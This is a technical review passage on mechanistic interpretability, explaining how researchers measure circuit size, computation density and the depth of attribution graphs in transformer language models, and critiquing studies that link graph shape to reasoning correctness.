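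Their results are averages over ordinary text, in which few tokens need any reasoning. A long chain used for one token in a thousand would hardly change these averages. They also acknowledge that different ways of using depth can coexist in one model.

Finding such a chain requires testing which layers build directly on which others. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer and measured how much the later layer's update changed. Most pairs of layers showed little effect, but a few showed a clearly larger one. The layers in these pairs were sometimes far apart, and some of the links ran from one token to a later one, as in an induction head. Edge-level pruning applies the same idea to individual connections.

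## Measuring how much of the network a prediction needs

Csordás and colleagues looked for links between whole layers. Researchers can also break a forward pass into millions of smaller links and look for the smallest set that still reproduces the prediction. If that set is small, the model uses only a small part of its capacity on that input.

### A forward pass as a graph

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, draw a graph with one node for each vector in the residual stream: the initial token vectors, and the vector at each position after every attention stage and every MLP. Each edge carries a vector into a node, and the node is the sum of its incoming edges. For each token in each layer there are:

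- one attention edge for each head and each position the head can read from
- one edge for the MLP
- two residual edges, which carry the existing vector past the attention heads and past the MLP.

Take a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a prompt of 100 tokens. The first 31 layers have 200 nodes each. The last layer has only 2, because the prediction depends only on the final token's vector there. Adding the 100 initial token vectors gives

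$$100 + 31\times 200 + 2 = 6{,}302 \text{ nodes}$$

A token can read from itself and every earlier token, so each head has 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 attention edges in a layer, or 100 in the last layer. There are also 31 × 100 + 1 = 3,101 combinations of a token and a layer, each with three more edges:

$$31\times 32\times 5{,}050 + 32\times 100 + 3\times 3{,}101 = 5{,}022{,}103 \text{ edges}$$

Attention accounts for 99.8% of these edges because the graph splits attention by head and by position but treats each MLP as a single edge. Keeping 1% of the edges therefore doesn't mean keeping 1% of the weights or arithmetic. The number of attention edges grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a 200-token prompt has almost four times as many edges as a 100-token prompt.

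Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the graph differently. They don't separate token positions, and they connect each component directly to every later one instead of using residual edges, which gives about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Percentages of the two graphs therefore can't be compared.

### Three ways to choose edges

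Conmy and colleagues automated the search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs prompts that show some behaviour and matching contrast prompts that don't. For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the contrast prompts the first year ends in 01, so almost any number would fit. ACDC then works backwards:

1. Run the model on the contrast prompts and store the value of every edge.
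2. Start at the output node. For each edge into it, substitute the stored value and run the model on the original prompts.
3. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's prediction by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Do the same for each earlier node.

On the dates task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

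ACDC needs roughly one run of the model per edge, which is impractical for a graph with five million edges. It can also miss parts of a circuit, especially heads that make the right answer less likely. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced edges with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from contrast prompts.

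Attribution patching replaces the repeated runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of changing an edge by

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{contrast}} - e_{\text{original}})\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{original}}}$$

where e is the vector on the edge and L is a score for how well the model does the task. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges at once. The method then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects, whether positive or negative.

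The individual estimates are poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Even so, Syed and colleagues' method recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did, on average across three tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because the ranking of the edges matters more than the exact size of each effect. The method can't use KL divergence as its score. Before any edge changes, the divergence from the full model is 0, its minimum, so all the gradients are 0 too.

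Information flow routes need no contrast prompts. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score an edge by how close its vector z comes to the node's total y:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z-y\rVert_1,\ 0)$$

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its proximity divided by the sum of the proximities of all edges into the same node. Suppose the vectors (3, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (4, 0). Their proximities are 2 and 0, so the first edge has importance 1 and the second has importance 0. The method starts at the output, keeps every edge whose importance is above a threshold, and then repeats this step at the nodes those edges come from.

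| Method | How it judges an edge | Cost | Contrast prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | replaces it and reruns the model | about one forward pass per edge | yes |
| Attribution patching | estimates the effect from a gradient | two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges | yes |
| Information flow routes | compares its vector with the node's total | one forward pass for all edges | no |

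For 50 prompts from the indirect-object task, Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

### What contrast prompts leave out

ACDC and attribution patching tend to leave out edges that do the same thing on both sets of prompts. On the indirect-object task, Ferrando and Voita found most of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, plus several that were active on nearly every prompt. Subtracting the results for contrast prompts removed the extra heads. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, likewise describes information flow routes as producing larger circuits with more generic parts. The 68 edges for the dates task therefore carry the difference between the two sets of prompts, and GPT-2 small needs more than these edges to produce a year.

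The choice of contrast also matters. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads for comparing years were just as important when the first year ended in 01, since the model still had to rule out 00, but less important when it ended in 00. A contrast with 01 can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

Better searches also find smaller circuits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives every edge an adjustable weight, trains the weights by gradient descent, and rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuits this method finds in GPT-2 have less than half as many edges as equally faithful circuits found by ACDC or attribution patching. An edge count from any of these methods is an upper bound on the size of the smallest equally faithful circuit.

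### How to calculate computation density

Kervadec and colleagues wanted to measure ordinary text prediction, for which there is no obvious contrast prompt. They adapted information flow routes to build subgraphs of many sizes, which they call traces. Their computation density summarises how quickly the error falls as the trace grows:

1. Run the full model once and score every edge by the size of its vector, ‖z‖₁, divided by the total for all edges into the same node.
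2. Start at the final node. Repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the trace, until the trace contains the chosen fraction of all edges.
3. Run the model again with only these edges, replacing all the others with zero.
4. Measure how far the new prediction is from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other sizes and calculate the area under the curve of error against size.

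In the two-vector example, the scores based on size are 4/6 and 2/6, so the edge that scored zero on proximity now gets a third of the total importance. Kervadec and colleagues found that scores based on size gave lower errors than scores based on direction.

They measure the error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

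$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v) - \hat P(v)|$$

If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 70%, "John" 20% and "it" 10%, and the trace gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. "Mary" is the most likely token in both predictions, so comparing only the most likely tokens would show no error.

Suppose a model has the errors in this table (the numbers are invented). The area between two points is the width of the interval times the average of the two errors.

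| Fraction of edges kept | Error | Area since the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.0360 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.1350 |

The density is the total, about 0.18. If the error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, the density would be 0.5.

Building the traces takes much less time than testing them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, scoring the edges for 100 inputs took 2 hours and 10 minutes on one GPU, and building traces of 26 sizes took 50 minutes. Running the model on all these traces took 32 hours.

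### Dense in January, sparse in May

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) published an earlier version of the measure in January. Their paper, *Sparse or Dense?*, concluded that language models generally compute densely. The error fell roughly linearly as the trace grew, and most inputs had densities near the middle of the scale. In May, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, by largely the same team, reported pervasive sparsity. About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovered the top 40–60% of the probability mass.

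| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion |
| Average input | 20 words | 40 words |
| Edge score | size of the vector | size relative to the node's other inputs |
| Search | keep connected edges above a threshold | add the best available edge up to a fixed size |
| Traces per input | 15 | 26 |
| Scale for trace size | linear | logarithmic |

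On a linear scale, everything below 1% falls in a narrow strip at the left edge of the graph, where a steep fall is easy to miss. But the scale can't explain the whole difference. In an example from *Sparse or Dense?*, the OLMo 2 7B traces that recovered the most likely token contained 30% of the edges on average. That is 300 times the figure from May, though a smaller trace might also have worked in January. The choice of models doesn't explain this gap either, because the May study also included OLMo 2 7B.

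Longer inputs may explain a little of it. Doubling the input length roughly quadruples the number of edges, so if a prediction needs twice as many edges, the fraction it needs falls by about half.

The new search probably matters even less. It adds the best available edge each time, so it takes all the connected edges above any given threshold before it takes one below. With the same scores, it would therefore pass through exactly the traces that the January search found. Its advantage is that it can stop at any size in between, including very small ones.

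That leaves the edge scores as the most likely cause. Because the residual stream grows with depth, unadjusted sizes tend to favour late layers. Suppose an edge with a vector of size 5 supplies half of an early node, and one of size 6 supplies 1% of a late node. The January method would take the late edge first, while the May method would take the early one. A trace built from unadjusted sizes may include many unimportant late edges before it includes the early ones it needs. But the May paper's comparison of scores doesn't include the January version, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

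Both methods only approximate the best trace, so neither result gives the true minimum. The high density found in January showed that the edges with the largest vectors were not enough to reproduce the output. It didn't rule out a better choice of edges, and the May traces suggest there was one.

In both papers, reproducing the full output takes much more of the graph than reproducing the most likely token. In the May study, the error fell slowly once the trace had more than 1% of the edges. Whether a model counts as sparse therefore depends on how much of its output a trace has to reproduce.

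### What the small traces contain

The traces that recover the most likely token consist of about 50% attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% MLP edges, even though attention makes up over 99% of the full graph. Traces for different inputs also overlap a good deal. In Qwen3-14B, the most common fifth of the components accounted for 80% of the edges in these traces.

As a check, Kervadec and colleagues removed the attention and MLP edges in a trace and kept the rest of the network. The error quickly became very high once the trace contained more than 0.01% of all edges. The edges are therefore important to the full model too, and don't just happen to work well together in isolation.

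The error fell steeply between 0.01% and 1% of the edges, a range Kervadec and colleagues call the construction phase. The shape of the graph explains part of this fall. In a 32-layer model, every path from an input token to the output has 64 edges, two for each layer. A 50-token prompt gives about 1.27 million edges, so a trace with 0.001% of them has only 13. That is too few to reach the input, so its prediction can't use any of the words in the prompt. A trace with 0.01% has 127 edges, which is enough for a complete path.

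The shape of the graph may also affect which layers appear in the traces. At 0.1%, about 80% of the edges come from the first half of the network, and larger traces have more late-layer edges. Kervadec and colleagues connect this with Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers mostly refine the current prediction. However, a trace that reads from several tokens needs a path to the input for each of them, and these paths merge as they go up through the layers. Early layers will therefore tend to have more edges even if they aren't more important. Comparing the traces with random connected traces of the same size would help separate the two effects.

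### What density correlates with

An input with high density in one model tends to have high density in others. The average correlation between two models was 0.48 in the January study and 0.52 in the May study. In both studies, density also rose with the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its output, but this correlation was weak. In the May study, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22.

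Shared uncertainty can't explain much of the agreement between models. Even if the models' uncertainty matched on every input, a correlation of 0.22 between uncertainty and density in each model would alone produce a correlation of only about 0.05 between their densities. Input length is a more plausible explanation. All the models processed the same sentences, and longer sentences produce computation graphs with far more edges, which could lower the fraction needed. Neither paper reports the correlation for inputs of equal length.

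Rare words had higher densities in both studies. In the May study, the correlation between density and the frequency of the most likely next token was between −0.45 and −0.22. In the January study, Kervadec and colleagues also had models continue short prompts and found that density often fell as the text got longer, though the pattern was clear in only three of five models.

The team suggests that models use more resources for harder inputs. That may be right, but the error measure could also produce some of the correlations. If the full model gives one token a probability of 99%, a trace only has to favour that token strongly. If the model spreads its prediction over a thousand tokens, the trace has to match all of them. One of the high-density examples from January, with a score of 0.8, is a sentence about the history of mathematics followed by the single word "Then", after which almost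 anything could come. A common word may also be easy to recover because a trace that hardly uses the prompt would predict it anyway.

It is also unclear which part of the curve the May correlations reflect. The paper describes density as the area over the logarithm of trace size, but its formula uses plain differences in size. Under that formula, the first 1% of the edges can contribute at most 0.01 to the density, although 17 of the 26 sizes tested are in that range, so the construction phase would hardly affect the correlations. In the invented example, the interval from 0.1 to 1 accounts for 79% of the area above 0.01 on a plain scale, but 27% on a logarithmic one.

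Both studies also replace the removed edges with zeros, which can put a network into states it doesn't normally reach. This may raise the error and make the computation look denser than it is. Kervadec and colleagues got similar results in May with a gentler way of removing attention edges, but they didn't try replacing edges with their average values.

### Circuit size at a fixed loss

Circuit sizes are easier to compare if every circuit has to do its task equally well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this approach to test whether keeping most weights at zero during training produces simpler circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

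They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer. They replaced every neuron or channel outside the circuit with its average value over the training text. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining neurons and channels.

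By this count, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code about as well. Part of the gap may come from the pruning method, which removes neurons and channels but not individual weights. If a dense circuit keeps 10 neurons that can each read from 10 channels, all 100 weights between them count, even if most have almost no effect. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune the weights directly, which could shrink the dense circuits.

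The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An MLP in the first layer produces two signals at the opening quote, one that marks it as a quote and one that encodes its type. A head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues call a circuit's size "only a proxy" for how well people can understand it. For example, in their circuit for closing nested lists, one head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. This explanation, unlike a count of edges, implies that a long list should dilute the average and make the model miss the double bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in their model and in dense models of similar ability.

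The count for that circuit also depends on how much of the surrounding network it includes. A simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The channels in the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the explanation leaves out another 59 neurons and channels with 1,217 edges.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so weight sparsity is not a practical way to build a frontier model, but it makes small models easier to study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

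### Size and the order of steps

The size of a circuit doesn't show the order of its steps, and neither does the number of layers a model uses. In Gao and colleagues' models, the string circuit has 9 edges and the simplified list circuit has 4, but both have two main components in sequence.

The longest path through a trace doesn't reliably give the depth of the computation. In Kervadec and colleagues' graph, every complete path in a 32-layer model has 64 edges. Leaving out the residual edges and counting only attention heads and MLPs can overstate the depth. Each MLP reads the sum of everything earlier layers wrote at its position, so a trace that includes the MLPs of all 32 layers at one position has a path through all 32, even if each MLP makes a small correction that doesn't depend on the others' outputs.

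Researchers can test whether one component uses another's output only if the graph has a separate edge between the two. ACDC's graph has such edges between heads and MLPs, and attribution graphs have them between learned features.

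## Measuring the depth and shape of attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which learned features were active on one prompt and how strongly each directly affected the others and the output. The length of a path through the graph is the number of links in a chain of features from a word in the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the version that the later studies below build on, and used path length to compare graphs.

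*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a simple example. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its attribution graph has a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The path through Texas looks like two steps of reasoning, while the direct connection looks more like a remembered association.

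### Transcoders in place of MLPs

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they make poor nodes. Ameisen and colleagues instead train a transcoder, a second network that takes the same input as an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. It uses a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder has a similar dictionary but reproduces its own input.

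A per-layer transcoder stands in for a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

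The W's are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero.

For an 18-layer research model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. When the researchers swapped it in for all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts. (They tested tokens that the original model predicted correctly, but with less than 80% confidence.) For each prompt they want to study, they therefore build a corrected copy:

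1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the recorded values.
3. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position.

On that prompt, the copy produces exactly the same output as the original. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likeliest output tokens and the corrections from step 3, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

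$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes from s to t through residual connections and frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If a Texas feature gets 5 from "Dallas" and −1 from something else, its input is 4. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the method can't trace what produced the part that the transcoder missed.

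### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. These edges connect features, so their number isn't comparable with counts of edges between heads and MLPs. To find the important edges, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

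They then keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence, and the most important edges between those nodes, up to 98%. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. They chose both thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable. For one prompt that ends in an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at a node threshold of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%.

### Longest path and mean path length

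The longest path is the largest number of edges one can follow from a prompt token to the output. It counts a path with almost no influence as fully as the main one. The mean path length weights each path by its strength. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the entries of Aᵏ give the total strength of all paths with exactly k edges. With m_k for the total strength of such paths from the prompt's tokens to the output,

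$$\text{mean path length} = \frac{\sum_k k\,m_k}{\sum_k m_k}$$

Suppose that in the Dallas graph the output gets 0.4 of its input directly from "Dallas" and 0.6 from a Texas feature, which gets all of its own input from "Dallas". (These numbers are invented.) The longest path has length 2, and the weighted mean path length is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6.

Now suppose the transcoder has two Texas features in successive layers, and the second repeats the first. The longest path rises to 3 and the mean to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The model still computes only the state and then its capital, so neither increase reflects an extra step of reasoning.

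Pruning can never lengthen the longest path, but it can move the mean in either direction. Suppose a six-edge path supplies 2% of the output's input and the shares of the other two paths shrink to compensate. The longest path is then 6, but the mean is only about 1.69. Removing the weak path brings the longest path back down to 2. In the original example, removing the direct edge would raise the mean to 2, and removing the Texas feature would lower it to 1.

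Taking absolute values can also distort the mean path length when effects cancel. Suppose "Dallas" contributes +2 to the output directly, +4 through one feature and −4 through another. The two features have no net effect, but they account for 80% of the scaled input, so the mean path length is 1.8.

### Chains that the transcoder creates or hides

Chains of near-copies occur in real graphs. Because the residual stream grows with depth, information from an early layer fades unless later layers amplify it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each layer that amplifies the information, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that writes to all of those layers.

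For the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path length was 3.7 in the attribution graph built with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 in the one built with a cross-layer transcoder. The per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1.

The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so if the original model does the same thing, the graph misrepresents it. Because Dallas and Texas so often occur together, a cross-layer feature for Dallas might even learn to write "Texas" directly into later layers, and the graph would then omit a real step. Several graphs with different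 depths may fit the same model equally well.

Researchers can also merge near-copies by hand. Ameisen and colleagues group features that play similar roles on a prompt into "supernodes", such as one that combines three features for different uses of the word "digital". No automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed, so the depth of their simplified diagrams depends partly on their judgement.

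Some links reflect a real constraint on what one feature can compute. In an addition problem, a feature's input before the threshold is the sum of a contribution from each number. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the inputs for the second pair of problems add up to the same total as the inputs for the first pair. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

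Claude 3.5 Haiku uses intermediate features to add 36 and 59. One of them responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum in parallel, which makes the graph wider but not deeper. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, which has the wrong last digit but is roughly the right size.

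### Steps that happen in the attention weights

Freezing the attention weights can hide steps, as it did in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". An induction head would need a two-step path to find the name, but the attribution graph shows only direct edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction.

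The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after option B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A shallow graph is therefore weak evidence of shallow reasoning when the reasoning determines where the model attends.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces some of these missing links in a graph of attention heads and MLPs by dividing the credit for a head's output among the earlier components that shaped its queries, keys and values. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, previous-token heads appeared among the inputs to the induction heads' keys in 98% of cases, consistent with the circuit found by hand. But components in the first layer got a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained the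 task, so a component that contributes a great deal to a prediction isn't necessarily what makes it correct.

### Testing a path in the original model

The corrected copy matches the original model's output but may reach it by a different mechanism, so researchers suppress features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. If the graph has a path from feature A to B to C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B as long as attention stays frozen, because the edge from A to B was calculated from this direct effect. Checking whether C also changes is therefore more informative.

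Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also changed the same activations in the original model and in its corrected copy. The two models responded fairly similarly one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. Long paths are therefore the hardest to trust, which is a problem for measures of depth because they rely on long paths most.

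### Graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, 2026) tested whether they could tell that a reasoning step is wrong from its graph. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems with a chain of thought and built a graph for each step, using per-layer transcoders with 131,072 features each.

| Task | Steps | Incorrect |
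|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic with single-digit numbers | 155,434 | 1.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths questions) | 8,737 | 6.6% |

A larger Llama model judged every step. For the first two tasks, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value, and the researchers kept only the steps on which both checks agreed. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can be a correct calculation that uses a wrong number.

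Each graph traces the model's prediction at the last token of a step. Zhao and colleagues pruned it to about 80% of the influence and described it with three groups of numbers:

- **Global statistics:** how many features are active, the probability of the likeliest next token, and the entropy of the prediction.
- **Node statistics:** how active and influential the features are, how much influence comes from error nodes, and how many features are active in each layer.
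- **Topology:** the number and density of edges, how central the best-connected nodes are, and path lengths, including the shortest path from any prompt token to the output.

They trained a classifier on these numbers and measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. A score of 50 is equivalent to random guessing, and 100 is perfect.

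| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Within each task, the classifier clearly beat methods that use only output probabilities or internal vectors. It would still raise many false alarms because errors are rare. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, it has to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps containing 120 errors, it would catch 114 of the errors but also flag nearly 3,700 correct steps.

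Classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on Boolean expressions did worse than chance on GSM8K, and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different traces in different tasks. The classifier therefore probably did not find a general sign of bad reasoning, such as a path that is too short.

The shape of the graph also contributed less than the other measurements. On arithmetic, the score fell from 92.5 to 90.9 without the topology group, to 89.6 without the global statistics, and to 88.3 without the node statistics. The groups overlap, so topology might score well on its own, but most of the high score doesn't depend on path lengths or density.

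### Confidence and the type of step

Confidence alone can't explain the results. The probability of the most likely token scored only 61.9 on arithmetic, and entropy scored 60.0. But confidence also affects the graph. Zhao and colleagues traced each graph back from enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. A confident prediction may have one output node and an uncertain one ten, which changes the node count and density even if the rest of the computation is similar.

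Differences in the type of step are a more serious problem. On GSM8K, the judge had instructions to count introductory phrases and accurate restatements as correct. A line like "Let's solve this step by step" can hardly be wrong, and its graph may look different from the graph of a calculation. A classifier could do better than chance just by recognising such lines.

This may also explain a pattern Zhao and colleagues found when they plotted the graphs in two dimensions. Incorrect steps lay within the range of correct ones, but some correct steps lay in a region with no errors. Zhao and colleagues interpret this region as a zone of "computational integrity", although it might just contain steps that are hard to get wrong.

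Length could also explain part of the classifier's lead, because the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 94.8% with three operators to 52.8% with ten, and longer expressions make longer prompts. It can't explain all of the lead, since the classifier stayed ahead among problems with the same number of operators. But a step's position in the solution still varies among those problems, and none of the baselines uses a step's position, length or type.

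Zhao and colleagues corrected two arithmetic errors, each by changing a single feature. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and correctly answered 147. For −(5 + 4 × 9), they amplified a multiplication feature, and the model's answer changed from −42 to the correct −41.

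Zhao and colleagues call these two selected examples a proof of concept. They show that the features influence which operation the model writes next. They don't test whether the graph's shape matters, because nobody changed its depth or density and observed the result.

### Deeper graphs behind correct answers

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct link between depth and correctness. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct questions that require facts from several passages, taken from the datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The model answered with a chain of thought, and another model judged the answers. For each dataset, the researchers compared the graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on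 six metrics. V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges.

| Metric | Definition | In correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | most edges on any directed path | higher |
| Average degree | edges into and out of a node, averaged over nodes | higher |
| Edge density | \|E\| / (\|V\|(\|V\| − 1)) | higher |
| Disconnected triads | share of three-node groups with no edges | lower |
| Branch triads | share of three-node groups in which two nodes point to the third | higher |
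| Maximum PageRank | highest score of any node, where links from high-scoring nodes count for more | lower |

The differences went in the same direction in all three datasets, and Guo and colleagues report similar results for Qwen-3 8B. They conclude that correct answers come from deeper and better-connected reasoning. However, they show the differences only in radar charts, without numerical effect sizes, so it's hard to tell whether a typical correct answer has a much longer path or only a slightly longer one.

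The six metrics also overlap heavily. Each edge leaves one node and enters another, so the average degree is 2|E|/|V|, and dividing this by 2(|V| − 1) gives the density. In a graph with 100 nodes and 495 randomly placed edges, with at most one edge between any two nodes, the average degree is 9.9, the density is 5%, and about 73% of triads are disconnected. Doubling the number of edges changes these to 19.8, 10% and about 51%. Adding edges can lengthen the longest path but can never shorten it. Much of the pattern could therefore arise just because the graphs of correct answers have more edges.

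The branch triads are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues define them as two nodes pointing to a third, which would mean that information converges, but when they discuss the results, they describe the same metric as information spreading from one node to several.

### Answer length in the retrieval graphs

Guo and colleagues describe nodes in two ways, and the meaning of the longest path depends on which one applies. Their definition has a node for each token at each layer, so the number of layers limits the length of a path. But in describing how they build the graphs, they say they add up the effects of all features at a token, which leaves one node per token. A path can then pass through as many nodes as there are tokens, so longer answers can have "deeper" graphs just because they contain more tokens.

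They balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect answers but don't describe matching them by length, so length could account for some of the difference in depth. More nodes would also tend to lower the maximum PageRank, since the scores add up to 1. Length can't easily explain the higher density, because a larger graph with the same average degree is less dense.

Guo and colleagues also trained a graph neural network to detect incorrect answers. On 500 held-out answers per dataset, it improved accuracy by an average of 11.5% over asking the model to judge its own answer. The network adds up values over all nodes, so it can respond to the graph's size as well as its structure. A classifier that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer would be a more informative baseline.

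On 667 MuSiQue questions with both helpful and distracting passages, correct answers had stronger connections among the question's tokens, particularly in early layers. Their intervention increased attention between those tokens by half in the early layers and halved attention to the retrieved passages there. In later layers, it strengthened the link between the question and the generated text. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

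This suggests that attention to the question matters, though the researchers had found the pattern on the same 667 questions. The result provides little evidence about depth, because the intervention changes the attention weights, which the graphs hold fixed, and the gain could come from ignoring distracting passages without a longer chain of reasoning.

### Gaps in the transcoder

A poor transcoder can make a graph look shallow. In the Dallas example, suppose the transcoder captures only half of what activates the Texas feature, so that an error node supplies the rest. The direct path from "Dallas" still has a strength of 0.4, but the path through Texas falls to 0.3. The mean path length becomes

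$$\frac{0.4\times 1 + 0.3\times 2}{0.7} \approx 1.43$$

instead of 1.6. If the transcoder misses the Texas feature altogether, an error node takes its place and both the longest path and the mean fall to 1, although the model still takes two steps.

The 0.7 in this example is the replacement score, Ameisen and colleagues' term for the share of the influence on the output that the graph can trace back to the prompt. In one of their examples, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, the type that Zhao and colleagues used.

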